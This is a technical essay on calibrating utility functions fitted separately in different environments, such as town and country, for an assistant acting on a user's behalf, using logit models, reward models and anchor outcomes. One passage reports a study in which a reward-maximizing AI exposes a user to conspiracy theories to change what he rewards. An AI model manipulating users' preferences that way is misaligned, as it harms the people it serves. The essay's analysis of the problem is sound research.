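# Putting utility functions from different environments on one scale

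## Why separately fitted utility functions share no scale, and when that matters

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome a person might face, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. Economists fit these functions to people's choices. AI developers do something similar when they train a model on human judgements about which of two results is better, and the fitted numbers can then guide what an AI system does on someone's behalf.

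People's preferences depend on where and how they live. Someone may care a good deal about the theatre and not at all about vegetables while living in a city, but the reverse after two years in a village. A natural approach is to fit a separate utility function in each environment, meaning the circumstances in which a person lives and chooses. Each function may describe the person well, but its zero and unit are arbitrary, so a 10 from the city and a 10 from the village need not represent the same amount of utility. An AI that serves the person in both places will sometimes have to add or compare the two sets of numbers, and the functions alone do not determine how.

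People disagree about whether separate functions are even a sound starting point. In "Introduction to Reducing Goodhart", the first post in his AI alignment sequence *Reducing Goodhart* (about 2021), Charlie Steiner argued that humans have no single true utility function for an AI to discover, partly because what an observer infers about someone's preferences depends on the state of the environment. In the comments, Mass_Driver saw little problem with this (*All of Mass_Driver's Comments + Replies*, LessWrong), arguing that preferences may vary with the environment as long as the person has coherent preferences within each environment and about which environment to be in. For example, a person might prefer apples in the ancestral environment, Doritos in the modern one, and a simulated wafer that triggers bliss in some transhuman future. On this view, an AI should check which environment the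 person is in before choosing their food, and if it also controls the environment, it should put them in the one they prefer.

Steiner replied that people are not coherent even within one environment. Nobody's brain stores a real number for each state of the world. When someone is offered Doritos or an apple and says "apple", an observer updates a model of that person, but the person's behaviour is sometimes irrational and fits a utility function badly. If one builds a person's overall utility function from local ones, the local ones already have this misfit. Steiner would rather get better at working with models of preference that are not utility functions.

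Steiner's reply seems right as a description of actual people, and noise in fitted utilities is one form of the problem it describes. But Mass_Driver's proposal has a separate gap, which would remain even if a person's preferences within each environment were perfectly coherent. The apple-eater's and Doritos-eater's utility functions could both be flawless, and they still wouldn't determine whether an apple then is worth more than a bag of Doritos now.

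### What the numbers contain

In decision theory, a lottery is a gamble over outcomes with known probabilities. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's ranking of lotteries meets a few conditions, some utility function represents it, meaning that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The ranking must cover every pair of lotteries and contain no cycles. If the person prefers one lottery to another, mixing a small enough chance of any other outcome into either one, however good or bad that outcome is, must not reverse the preference. Mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, must not change how the person ranks the two.

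Arbital's *Utility function* gives the example of an agent that assigns a utility of 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. The agent prefers certain vanilla (5) to a coin toss between chocolate and nothing (expected utility 4), and prefers a 70% chance of chocolate (5.6) to both. Doubling all the numbers, or adding 5 to each, changes none of these preferences. Both changes preserve the relative sizes of the steps, so the step from vanilla to chocolate is still 60% as large as the step from nothing to vanilla.

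Multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant is called a positive affine transformation. It is easy to see that these transformations do no harm. If v = αu + β with α positive, the expected v of any lottery is α times its expected u, plus β, so the lotteries keep their order. The converse is the important part, and Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, gives the short proof. Let U and V both represent the same preferences, and pick two outcomes x and y with x preferred to y. For any outcome z ranked between them there is a probability r at which the person is indifferent between z for certain and a lottery that yields x with probability r and y otherwise. Because U represents the preferences,

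U(z) = rU(x) + (1 − r)U(y), and so r = [U(z) − U(y)] / [U(x) − U(y)].

The number r is a fact about the person, so it must come out the same when one starts from V:

V(z) = V(y) + r[V(x) − V(y)].

Substituting the first expression for r into the second gives V(z) = αU(z) + β, where α = [V(x) − V(y)] / [U(x) − U(y)] and β = V(y) − αU(y). α is positive because both functions rank x above y. The same method works for outcomes better than x or worse than y. So the preferences determine the utility function only up to a choice of positive α and any β.

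All the information in a utility function is therefore in indifference probabilities like r. Each environment's function is fitted only to preferences the person has within that environment, so the data include no lottery comparing a town outcome with a country outcome. Without such a lottery, no indifference probability relates the two scales, and each fit has its own free α and β. More data of the same kind will make each function more precise but won't determine how the two scales are related.

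Economists face the same obstacle when they compare utilities between people. In 1957 R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa remarked that two people do not seem to share any "outside thing" against which both could measure their units. Caradonna and Raines (2026) quote this remark at the head of *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* and propose a way to supply such a thing. Suppose each person's utility rises by exactly t whenever that person receives t more units of some good, whatever else they have. Then one unit of utility is, for everybody, the value of one more unit of the good. Caradonna and Raines extend the idea from physical goods to any family of changes in the outcome that behaves like adding more of something and can be defined without mentioning anyone's preferences. A unit of this kind fixes a utility function up to an additive constant, so it removes the freedom in α but not in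 β. They do not claim that such utilities measure felt satisfaction. Where several common units are available, adding up the utilities will generally rank the outcomes differently depending on the unit, so somebody still has to choose the unit on other grounds.

The rewards in reinforcement learning, which score each step an agent takes, also have an arbitrary unit. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) examines a measure of distance between states in two different decision problems that depends partly on the difference in rewards. Multiplying all the rewards in one problem by a positive constant changes this distance without changing the best course of action. Two systems that differ only in the scale of their rewards are therefore measured as different.

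### A purchase before a move

Suppose an assistant must buy one thing for its user before anyone knows whether the user will live in town or in the country, which are equally likely. The first two columns of numbers show the utilities in each environment, and the last two show the expected utilities from averaging them.

| Option | Town | Country | Average of raw numbers | Average with country × 100 |
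|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre subscription | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Bicycle | 20 | 10 | 15 | 510 |
| Radio A | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Radio B | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Garden plot | 0 | 10 | 5 | 500 |

In town, the user is indifferent between the bicycle and a lottery with a 20% chance of the theatre subscription and an 80% chance of the garden plot. In the country, the user likes the bicycle and the garden plot equally, prefers either to the other three things, and is indifferent among those three.

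The theatre subscription scores higher with the raw numbers, 50 to 15. If we multiply the country column by 100, the bicycle scores higher, 510 to 50. This rescaling doesn't change the user's preferences in the country, their preferences in town, or the probabilities.

Only the theatre subscription or the bicycle can come first, whatever positive number multiplies the country column. The bicycle is as good as either radio in town and better in the country, and it is better than the garden plot in town and as good in the country. The choice between the bicycle and the theatre subscription depends on the exchange rate, λ, which is the number of town units that one country unit is worth. The theatre subscription scores ½ · 100 = 50, and the bicycle scores ½ · 20 + ½ · 10λ = 10 + 5λ. The bicycle therefore wins when λ is above 8, and the two tie when λ is exactly 8. The threshold is 8 because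 the theatre subscription is 80 units better for the user in town and the bicycle is 10 units better in the country, so these advantages balance when 10 country units are worth 80 town units.

Adding the raw numbers amounts to setting the exchange rate λ to 1 without a reason. To choose well, the assistant only needs to know whether λ is above or below 8.

The threshold depends on the probabilities. If p is the probability of living in town, the bicycle is the better choice when λ exceeds 8p/(1 − p), which is 2 at p = 0.2 and 72 at p = 0.9. Doubling λ has exactly the same effect on the choice as doubling the odds of living in the country, so it is hard to infer the exchange rate from behaviour. Decision theorists have studied this difficulty under the name of state-dependent utility, meaning utility that varies with the state of the world. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*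 (2022) discusses a man with Guillain-Barré syndrome who may recover within the year or may remain paralysed. If we assume that money is worth the same to his wife in both cases, her choices imply that she gives recovery a probability of 90%. But a dollar may well be worth more to her if he recovers. If it is worth three times as much, the same choices imply a probability of 75%, and we can't tell from her choices alone which interpretation is right.

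The inference also works in the other direction. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) shows that once some other method has established a person's actual beliefs, the claim that a dollar is twice as valuable in one state as in another, for example, gains a definite meaning. The assistant already has its probabilities, so only λ is unknown. But it has no record of choices the user made while uncertain about the environment, because the per-environment functions aren't based on such choices.

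Under fairly mild assumptions, a weighted average is at least the right form for the calculation. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) starts with much the same information as the assistant has, which is one hypothetical preference ranking for each state of the world. Each ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so the zero and unit of its utility function can be chosen independently of the others. If the rankings also satisfy an axiom called extended Pareto (roughly, an option preferred given each of two separate sets of states is also preferred given that one or the other obtains), they can be represented together by a probability-weighted average of state-dependent utilities. This representation is not unique, and the paper has to add a stronger assumption about agreement among the conditional rankings to make it so. The axiom therefore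 supports the formula ½u₁ + ½λu₂ but does not help determine λ.

### Which decisions need a common scale

Let u₁ be the town function and u₂ the country function. For any positive a₁ and a₂ and any b₁ and b₂, a₁u₁ + b₁ represents the same preferences as u₁, and a₂u₂ + b₂ represents the same preferences as u₂. The ratio a₂/a₁ is λ. The fitted functions don't determine these four constants, so they can't on their own support a conclusion that changes when one of the constants changes. How many of the constants matter depends on what the assistant has to decide.

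If the user lives in town and will stay there, the constants don't matter. The assistant picks whatever maximises a₁u₁(x) + b₁, which is the theatre subscription for every positive a₁ and every b₁. In the country it would be the bicycle or the garden plot. The constants also don't matter if the assistant can postpone the purchase until after the move. Mass_Driver's advice to check the environment before serving the food works in these cases without any calibration. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) defend learned reward functions within similar limits in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They think reward-based alignment may be appropriate as long as everyone understands the rewards as context-specific judgements, and that its downsides are limited when the system optimising those rewards is bounded and tool-like. They add that such reward models do not represent a person's preferences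 across contexts.

The purchase before the move is different, because one act has to serve an environment that is still uncertain. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of town and country. The score of an option x is

p₁[a₁u₁(x) + b₁] + p₂[a₂u₂(x) + b₂] = p₁a₁u₁(x) + p₂a₂u₂(x) + (p₁b₁ + p₂b₂).

The last bracket does not contain x. It adds the same amount to every option, and when one subtracts the score of y from the score of x it disappears:

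p₁a₁[u₁(x) − u₁(y)] + p₂a₂[u₂(x) − u₂(y)].

Adding 1,000 to every country utility in the table raises the theatre subscription from 50 to 550 and the bicycle from 15 to 515, so the gap stays at 35. The multipliers do not cancel from the gap, though only their ratio λ affects which option is ahead. A decision like this needs a unit comparison, which compares utility differences across environments. The two functions must therefore share a unit, but not necessarily a zero.

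Dividing a budget between environments has the same structure. Suppose the user will live in each place for half of every year, the assistant has a sum M to allocate, and utility in each place is the logarithm of the money spent there. If m₁ is the amount for town, total utility in town units is ln m₁ + λ ln(M − m₁), plus constants that don't depend on the allocation. The best m₁ is M/(1 + λ), so town gets half the budget at λ = 1 and a quarter at λ = 3.

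Now let the assistant choose where the user lives as well as what to buy. It has to weigh option x in town against option y in the country, and the difference between them is

[a₁u₁(x) + b₁] − [a₂u₂(y) + b₂] = a₁u₁(x) − a₂u₂(y) + (b₁ − b₂).

Here the constants b₁ and b₂ do not cancel. If we measure everything in town units from the town zero, then a₁ = 1 and b₁ = 0, and we can write c for b₂. The user's best option in town is the theatre subscription, at 100. The best in the country is the bicycle or the garden plot, at 10λ + c. Even an assistant that knew λ was exactly 8 could not tell which is better, because the country is better only if c is above 20, and preferences within each environment give no information about c. This decision needs a level comparison, which compares how good outcomes are across environments and requires a common zero as well as a common unit. A coherent preference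 about where to live can settle such a choice directly, but a ranking of the environments alone would not determine λ, which the purchase before the move depends on.

Welfare economists draw these distinctions for people, defining each by the transformations of the utilities that must leave the social ranking unchanged. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) sets out two of them. Under cardinal non-comparability, each person's utility may undergo its own positive affine transformation, with a separate multiplier and constant. Under cardinal unit comparability, everyone shares the multiplier but keeps a separate constant. Under cardinal full comparability, as *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) describes it, both levels and increments are comparable between people. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (2025) observes that engineers often assume full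 comparability without noticing. An assistant would make this mistake if it compared the 100 in the town column with the 10 in the country column and concluded that its user should live in town.

Refusing all comparison doesn't solve the problem either. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* cites a classical result, due to Amartya Sen and others, about rules that turn individual utilities into a social ranking. It concerns three demands that look modest: the rule must be continuous, it must rank one option above another when everybody prefers it, and its ranking of two options must not depend on anybody's utilities for a third. As the paper states the result, in general no rule can meet all three for every possible set of utilities under non-comparability. The theorem usually also demands that no single person dictate the ranking, and without that demand, dictatorial rules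 remain possible. For the assistant, such a rule would mean following the user's town preferences whenever they favour one option and using the country ones at most to break ties, even if the chance of the country were 99%. Statistical normalisation avoids the result by giving up the third demand, since it lets the whole menu of options influence each comparison.

Level comparisons matter for more than unusually powerful systems. Few assistants decide where their users live, but a system can also change the person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an AI whose actions alter the reward function by which its user judges those actions. In one example, the AI can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. At first, Bob scores each exposure at −100 and each step without one at 10. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist,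 who scores a further exposure at 100 and a step without one at −100. Over three steps, an AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's rewards, each scored by Bob as he is at that step, will expose him every time, because −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while never exposing him gives 10 + 10 + 10 = 30.

If we subtract 200 from both of the conspiracy theorist's numbers, he still prefers exposure to no exposure by the same margin of 200, so the new function describes him just as well. But three exposures now total −300, and the AI leaves Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that adding up rewards as they arise assumes that a person's different selves can be compared, which is contested, and they try to stay neutral on it. They also consider a repair in which the present Bob raises his objection in proportion to the number of steps, so that exposing him is never the best choice. But the converted Bob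 could raise his own numbers in response, and so on without end, so letting each self set its own scale does not produce a common one.

Making the environment part of the outcome does not put separately fitted utility functions on one scale. Joining the town and country columns gives a single function over ten pairs, such as "bicycle, in the country", but the relation between its two halves is whatever the two fits happened to produce. The function could meaningfully compare outcomes across environments only if the person had preferences between pairs from different environments and someone had fitted the function to those preferences. Carroll and colleagues discuss the corresponding move in their model, making the person's cognitive state part of the state of the world. They argue that on one reading this is the same as adding up rewards as they arise, and that on another it leaves open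 what the system should optimise.

The cancellation in the purchase example also depended on the assumption that the purchase doesn't affect where the user ends up. Suppose the chance of the country is 0.5 if the assistant buys the theatre subscription and 0.6 if it buys the bicycle, since a bicycle makes country life more practical. Take λ = 8, the rate at which the two purchases tied. The theatre subscription scores 50 + 0.5c and the bicycle 56 + 0.6c, so the bicycle leads by 6 + 0.1c. It loses if c is below −60, meaning that the country zero lies more than 60 town units below the town zero. In general, the difference in score between two options x and y contains the term [p₂(x) − p₂(y)](b₂ − b₁), which vanishes only when both options make the country equally likely or the two zeros coincide.

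Many real purchases have some such influence. Season theatre tickets, for example, give the user a reason to stay in town. Carroll and colleagues argue that most deployed systems will affect their users' preferences whether or not anyone intends it. Relying on a unit comparison therefore means assuming that the assistant's own effect on the user's circumstances is negligible. Even a small effect on the probabilities can matter, because it is multiplied by the gap between the two zeros, and the fitted functions don't limit the size of that gap.

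## Checking what the fitting method did to the numbers

A person's preferences do not determine the zero or unit of a fitted utility function, so the fitting method usually sets them. The most common methods base the unit on how consistently the person chooses, which makes consistent choosers appear to have strong preferences and inconsistent ones appear nearly indifferent.

### Strength and consistency

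People do not make the same choice every time, so a statistical model of choice has to leave room for noise. In the logit model, the probability that a person picks x over y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ[u(x) − u(y)])).

For pairwise comparisons, statisticians also call this the Bradley–Terry model. The positive number κ measures consistency. Bierlaire shows in *Derivation of the logit model* that as κ goes to 0, the person picks at random, and as κ grows without limit, the person always picks the better option.

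κ only ever appears multiplied by a utility difference. If we double κ and halve all the utilities, every choice probability stays the same, so even unlimited data determine only the product. Analysts commonly set κ to 1 and report the product as the utility. Bierlaire warns that κ still exists even though nobody can estimate it, and that this matters particularly when someone applies the model in a specific context.

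Suppose a user prefers one newspaper to another by 1 unit of utility, both in town and in the country. The user's choices are twice as noisy in the country, so κ is 2 in town and 1 in the country. The user then picks the preferred paper 88% of the time in town and 73% of the time in the country. An analyst who fits each environment separately, with κ set to 1, gets a utility difference of 2 in town and 1 in the country, so the user appears to care half as much about newspapers in the country.

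The user may really have cared half as much in the country and chosen with the same noise in both places. The percentages would again be 88 and 73. On the first account, one fitted country unit is worth two fitted town units (λ = 2), and on the second it is worth one (λ = 1). Asking the same question twice doesn't distinguish the two accounts. If the answers are independent, they will differ 21% of the time in town and 39% in the country on either account, because those figures follow from the 88% and the 73%.

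The purchase before the move can depend on this. Suppose the two columns of utilities were logit estimates multiplied by 20 to make them easier to read. The user would then pick the theatre subscription over the bicycle 98% of the time in town, and the bicycle over the theatre subscription 62% of the time in the country. Adding the columns without rescaling them assumes that the noise in the user's choices is equally large in both places, in a common unit of utility. If the noise is more than eight times as large in the country, perhaps because the user has only spent a few weekends there, the bicycle is the better purchase.

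*How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* shows the effect of consistency with an experiment in which strength of preference plays no part. In each of 6,100 trials, a single subject saw two coloured boxes on a screen and had to click the redder one. The boxes differed in redness by up to 60 points on a scale from 0 to 255, and the subject clicked the wrong one 9% of the time. A second experiment used 7,000 pairs drawn from colours that the subject easily confused, and a logistic curve fitted the clicks well. A "utility function" fitted to these clicks would give redder boxes higher numbers, but the size of the numbers would depend on how well the subject could tell reds apart, not on how much the subject liked red.

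The subject also clicked one of the two positions about 60% of the time, although the redder box appeared in each equally often. The paper suggests this may be due to left-eye dominance or an easier mouse movement. If the fitting method didn't account for this habit, the fitted utility function would wrongly include a preference for one side of the screen.

### Comparing two sets of choices

Consumer choice researchers run into this problem whenever they compare two countries, or survey answers with real purchases. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test for such cases in 1993, and *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory* (Hensher, Louviere and Swait, 1999) explains it. You can't estimate κ from a single set of choices, but with two sets you can estimate the ratio between their κs, provided that the underlying preferences are the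 same.

The analyst describes each option by K attributes, such as price and travel time, and assumes that utility is a weighted sum of them. Fitting the two data sets separately gives 2K weights. The analyst then fits both together with one set of K weights and a relative scale factor, which multiplies every weight in the second data set. This joint fit has K − 1 fewer free numbers, so it can't fit better than the separate ones. If it fits nearly as well, the data sets may differ only in scale, but if it fits much worse, the preferences differ. To decide what counts as much worse, the analyst doubles the loss in log-likelihood, a measure of fit, and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom.

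For example, if the weights are 2, 1 and −0.6 in town and 1, 0.5 and −0.3 in the country, a relative scale factor of ½ accounts for the whole difference. If the country weights are 1, 2 and −0.3, no single factor accounts for it. We can't test for a common factor when there is only one attribute, as with the newspapers, because any two numbers of the same sign are proportional.

Hensher and colleagues describe an application by Morikawa, who compared real choices between rail and car for intercity trips in the Netherlands with survey answers about the same kind of trip. The two sets of weights were proportional, within the error of the test, and the survey's scale factor relative to the real choices was 0.27. Hensher and colleagues attribute the smaller survey weights to noise in the answers, not to travellers caring less about everything when they filled in a questionnaire. They put the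 survey's error variance at about four times the variance in the real choices. But the scale factor in the logit model is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the error, so the standard deviation is about four times as large and the variance about fourteen times as large.

They also report more than a dozen tests of proportionality on data from different places and times, with few serious rejections. They conclude that many published differences in preference were probably differences in noise. This is useful evidence against reading raw weights as strength of preference, but weaker evidence that preferences stay the same when people move, because many of the tests compared surveys with real choices about the same goods, and a small sample can fail to show a real difference.

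Sometimes the test rejects the hypothesis that two groups have the same preferences. *Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* compared preferences in South Africa and Zimbabwe and obtained a chi-square of 44.47 (p < 0.01). Because the preferences differed, the researchers could not test for a difference in scale, so they modelled the two countries separately. *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, a study of lung cancer patients, also kept its Italian and Belgian data separate because their scales might differ. Separate models are enough for a researcher who wants results for each country, but they don't provide the exchange rate an assistant needs to add the two utility functions.

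The test tends to supply a scale factor when the assistant doesn't need one. If the country function is a rescaled copy of the town function, every positive λ gives the same ranking of the options, so the purchase doesn't depend on λ. In the purchase example, the user prefers the theatre subscription to the garden plot in town and the reverse in the country, so no positive factor turns one column into the other, even after adding a constant.

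The exchange rate does matter when dividing a budget, even if the preferences are the same. Suppose the fitted utility of money is ln m in town and ½ ln m in the country. If the factor of ½ comes entirely from noise, each place should get half the budget. If it reflects how much the user cares, town should get two thirds. The test can show that the factor is about ½, but not which explanation is right. The relative scale factor is the ratio of the two κs only if the user cares equally in both places, and the assistant has no basis for assuming that.

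Some researchers have tried to separate the two statistically. Noise changes all of a person's weights by the same factor, whereas tastes can vary one attribute at a time. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that even a flexible model can't use this difference to distinguish them. A model with separate random terms for noise and taste still estimates only their product. Such a model sometimes fits better than one with a single set of random weights, but they attribute this to the more flexible distribution produced by multiplying the two terms. The better fit is therefore no evidence that the model has isolated the noise.

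Hess and Rose are more hopeful about methods that bring in outside information, such as extra measurements that depend on the noise but not on the tastes. They do not direct their criticism at models that tie noise to measured characteristics of the person or the choice, but they warn that these models can also confuse noise with taste. *Extending the Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* incorporates such characteristics. An assistant might use how long its user has lived in each place, on the theory that newcomers choose less consistently. It would then have to assume that living somewhere longer makes people more consistent without changing how much they care about what they find there. That assumption is hard to accept when the reason for fitting separate functions was that preferences change with the environment.

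The simple version of the test also assumes that every option in a data set has the same amount of noise, independent of the noise in the others. Hensher and colleagues describe a study in which about 520 Missouri residents chose among campgrounds, cabins, lodges, hotels and staying at home. Letting the noise vary with the type of accommodation and with the surroundings that respondents preferred, from towns to wilderness, raised the log-likelihood from −6,962 to −6,749 with only eight additional parameters. If noise varies this much between options, one factor per environment may not be enough.

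Ratios of weights within one environment are safer than raw weights, which change with the amount of noise. If a minute of travel has a weight of −0.04 and a dollar of cost has a weight of −0.5, the traveller will pay 8 cents to save a minute. Doubling the noise would halve the weights to −0.02 and −0.25, but the traveller would still pay 8 cents. *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, by Davis, Burton and Kragt, uses two choice experiments to show that reported parameters vary with arbitrary decisions about normalisation, and gives examples of papers that overlook this.

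Taking a ratio of weights removes only a factor that they all share. Hensher and colleagues report a study of high-speed rail in Australia in which the estimated value of an hour's travel time was $4.63 under the simplest logit model and as much as $8.37 under models with more elaborate noise, all fitted to the same experiment. Willingness to pay also describes trade-offs within a single environment, so using it to compare environments requires assuming that a dollar is worth the same in both.

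### Learned rewards

Developers of language models often train a reward model, which scores responses, on people's judgments of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. They fit a Bradley–Terry model to these judgments. If r(q, A) is the score of response A to prompt q, the predicted probability that people prefer A to B depends only on r(q, A) − r(q, B). For each prompt q, we can therefore choose any number g(q) and add it to the scores of all the responses without changing any prediction.

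The trained model will still output particular scores, but when all the comparisons are within prompts, they don't directly determine g(q), which depends on the model's design and the details of training. So a response that scores 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one that scores 1 on another. This doesn't matter when a system picks the best response to a given prompt, because g(q) cancels. But if the prompts describe where the user lives, g(q) plays the same role as the constants b₁ and b₂ in the level comparison, and the scores can't show which place is better for the user.

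Score differences aren't safe to compare either. If people disagree more about the responses to one prompt than to another, the fitted differences for that prompt will be smaller, whether people care less about the result or find it harder to judge. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning normally assumes a fixed reward for each state and action, whereas human preferences drift. He adds that they may shift as people label many examples in a row, while the model treats the labels as independent. If a long session starts with questions about the town and ends with questions about the country, the two scales may differ because the person was tired.

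Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, leaves even more undetermined. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) characterise which reward functions remain possible given various kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons of whole sequences of actions. Often several reward functions fit equally well even with infinite data. Whether this matters depends on how the reward is used, so they compare the ambiguity left by each data source with the changes to the reward that would not affect each task's result.

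To see where the extra freedom comes from, suppose a person gets 5 units of reward for entering the kitchen and loses 5 for leaving it. If the day always ends in the bedroom, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, these gains and losses add the same total to every possible day. They do not affect what the person does, so watching the person cannot reveal them. But they make entering the kitchen look valuable to anyone who reads the reward function one step at a time.

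We can write this down for a person who looks ahead and chooses with logit noise. Let π(a|s) be the probability of taking action a in state s, V(s) the value of being in state s, and γ the weight on the next step. Then

r(s, a) = (1/κ) ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

where E averages over the states s′ to which the action may lead. We can put any function we like in place of V and get a reward function that explains the behaviour perfectly. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, there are 40 such equations, but 50 unknowns, namely 40 rewards and 10 values.

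Watching the person in a second environment, which in this literature usually means one where actions lead to different states, can help. If the reward is the same in both, then with 10 states and 4 actions the second environment adds 40 equations but only 10 unknowns, the new values, making 80 equations for 60 unknowns. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that behaviour in two environments can determine the reward, up to an added constant, if the environments differ in the right ways. This also requires knowing κ, since multiplying the reward and the values by 10 and dividing κ by 10 leaves the behaviour unchanged.

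The assistant can't assume that the reward is the same in both environments, because the user may want different things in town and in the country. Fitting a separate reward function for each gives 80 equations and 100 unknowns, so the second environment doesn't link the scales. Using the method anyway would force one reward function onto two sets of preferences.

### Checks before calibrating

The first check is whether someone has already rescaled the numbers. *Debiasing or regularisation?* (Sugden, 2022) describes how health economists set the utility of death to 0 and that of full health to 1. If a developer has likewise set the worst and best options in each environment to 0 and 1, adding the functions treats the range from worst to best as equally important in every environment. This may be defensible, but the person's choices provide no evidence for it.

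It also matters whether both functions come from the same kind of question. Sugden compares two standard ways of finding the utility of a health state. One is to ask what chance of full health, with death otherwise, would be as good as being in that state for certain. The other is to fix the chance and ask which state would be as good as the gamble. Both methods would give the same utility for a person who maximises expected utility, but in practice the first usually gives a higher one. One explanation is that people answering the first question treat the certain state as something they already have and would be risking.

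Sugden discusses a proposal to correct for this by estimating people's aversion to losses and their distortion of probabilities, then removing both. He doubts that this recovers anyone's true preferences, but defends it as a way to make answers consistent enough for public decisions. For the assistant, asking the same questions in both environments is simpler, though the questions may still have different effects in each.

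Hensher and colleagues point out that choices can look random to an analyst even if the person is deterministic, because the analyst doesn't observe everything that matters. Suppose a user in the country cycles instead of taking the bus on 73% of days. A logit model gives cycling an advantage of 1 unit, but if the user cycles whenever it is dry, that unit reflects how often it rains. Asking the same question twice under the same conditions does help here. The model predicts that the answers will differ 39% of the time, but they never do, so the analyst should add the weather to the model before comparing scales.

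Finally, the data may support only a ranking. If a user picks the bicycle over the radio 20 times out of 20, the logit model has no finite best estimate, because a larger utility difference always fits slightly better. Software usually avoids this by penalizing large values, and the penalty then determines the estimate. For example, adding one imaginary choice of each item gives a difference of ln 21, or about 3.0. If the user picks the bicycle 200 times out of 200, the same method gives about 5.3, so the preference looks stronger only because the user answered more questions.

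Ratings have a similar weakness, since a step from 2 to 3 on a seven-point scale may not reflect the same difference in utility as a step from 6 to 7. Hensher and colleagues recommend converting ratings into the choices they imply and dropping any conclusion that no longer holds. Even when choices are noisy enough for a logit fit, the spacing of the utilities depends on the assumed noise distribution. If a person picks one option over a reference 60% of the time and another 99% of the time, the second option's utility advantage over the reference is about 11 times the first's under logit noise and about 9 times under normally distributed noise.

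The assistant will use these numbers to calculate expected utilities, so the best check is a lottery within one environment. The town numbers imply that the user is indifferent between the bicycle and a lottery with a 20% chance of the theatre subscription and an 80% chance of the garden plot. If the user is instead indifferent when the chance of the subscription is 40%, the town utilities are badly spaced, and no exchange rate will correct the spacing. A reliable ranking in each environment would still narrow the purchase to the bicycle or the theatre subscription. To choose between those two, the assistant would need better data from within each environment before it looked for λ.

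## Calibrating with outcomes found in both environments

Once the utilities within each environment are sound, the assistant can look for outcomes that occur in both environments and that it has reason to think are equally good in each. Two of these outcomes, or anchors, are enough to convert one function into the units of the other, just as the freezing and boiling points of water are enough to convert Fahrenheit into Celsius.

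### Solving for the unit and the zero

Suppose the user in the purchase example makes tea and sleeps in the same way wherever they live. The assistant picks an electric kettle as the lower anchor and a good mattress as the upper one. The kettle scores 10 on the town function and 2 on the country function, and the mattress scores 40 and 7. A country utility of u₂ is worth λu₂ + c in town units. If both anchors are equally good in both places, then

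10 = 2λ + c and 40 = 7λ + c.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 30 = 5λ, so λ = 6 and c = 10 − 12 = −2. For any lower anchor L and upper anchor H,

λ = [u₁(H) − u₁(L)] / [u₂(H) − u₂(L)] and c = u₁(L) − λu₂(L).

In town units, the theatre subscription is now worth 100 in town and −2 in the country, for an average of 49. The bicycle is worth 20 and 58, for an average of 39, so the assistant should buy the theatre subscription.

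If the mattress had scored 55 in town instead of 40, λ would be 9 and c would be −8. The theatre subscription would then average 46 and the bicycle 51. The two purchases tie when the mattress scores 50, so an error of 10 units in that one fitted score can change the decision.

The two equations assume that living in town with only the kettle is exactly as good, all things considered, as living in the country with only the kettle. A user who prefers country life in general would reject this, but might still agree that swapping the kettle for the mattress is the same improvement in both places. This weaker assumption, an anchored difference, gives λ = 6 but leaves c unknown. Knowing λ is enough to decide on the purchase before the move or to divide a budget.

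A single anchor gives only the equation 10 = 2λ + c, which many pairs of λ and c satisfy. It supports a few level comparisons, because anything better than the kettle in the country must be better than anything worse than the kettle in town. The bicycle in the country therefore beats the garden plot in town at any exchange rate. But the anchor doesn't settle the purchase before the move. It also doesn't settle where to live, because the best country option beats the theatre subscription in town only if λ is above 11.25.

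With two full anchors, the assistant can also decide where the user should live. The best country option is worth 58 town units when the mattress scores 40 and 82 when it scores 55. Both are below 100, so the user should live in town either way, although what to buy before the move depends on the mattress's score.

### Testing the anchors against each other

Any two anchors that differ in value will produce an exchange rate, even if they are not equally good in both places. A third anchor can reveal the mistake. With λ = 6 and c = −2, a reading lamp that scores 3 in the country should score 6 × 3 − 2 = 16 in town. If it scores 22, either one of the three anchors is not equally good in both places or one of the functions is wrong.

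This test uses only information from within each environment. In the country, the user is indifferent between the lamp and a lottery with a 20% chance of the mattress and an 80% chance of the kettle, because (3 − 2)/(7 − 2) = 0.2. In town, the lottery needs a 40% chance of the mattress for the user to be indifferent, because (22 − 10)/(40 − 10) = 0.4. If all three anchors kept their value, the two probabilities would be equal.

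The test doesn't identify the faulty anchor. The kettle and the mattress give an exchange rate of 6, the lamp and the mattress give 4.5, and the kettle and the lamp give 12, which would make the bicycle the better purchase. The rate of 12 is the least trustworthy, because the kettle and the lamp are only 1 unit apart in the country. A small error in either score is large compared with that gap, so it is better to choose anchors whose scores are far apart.

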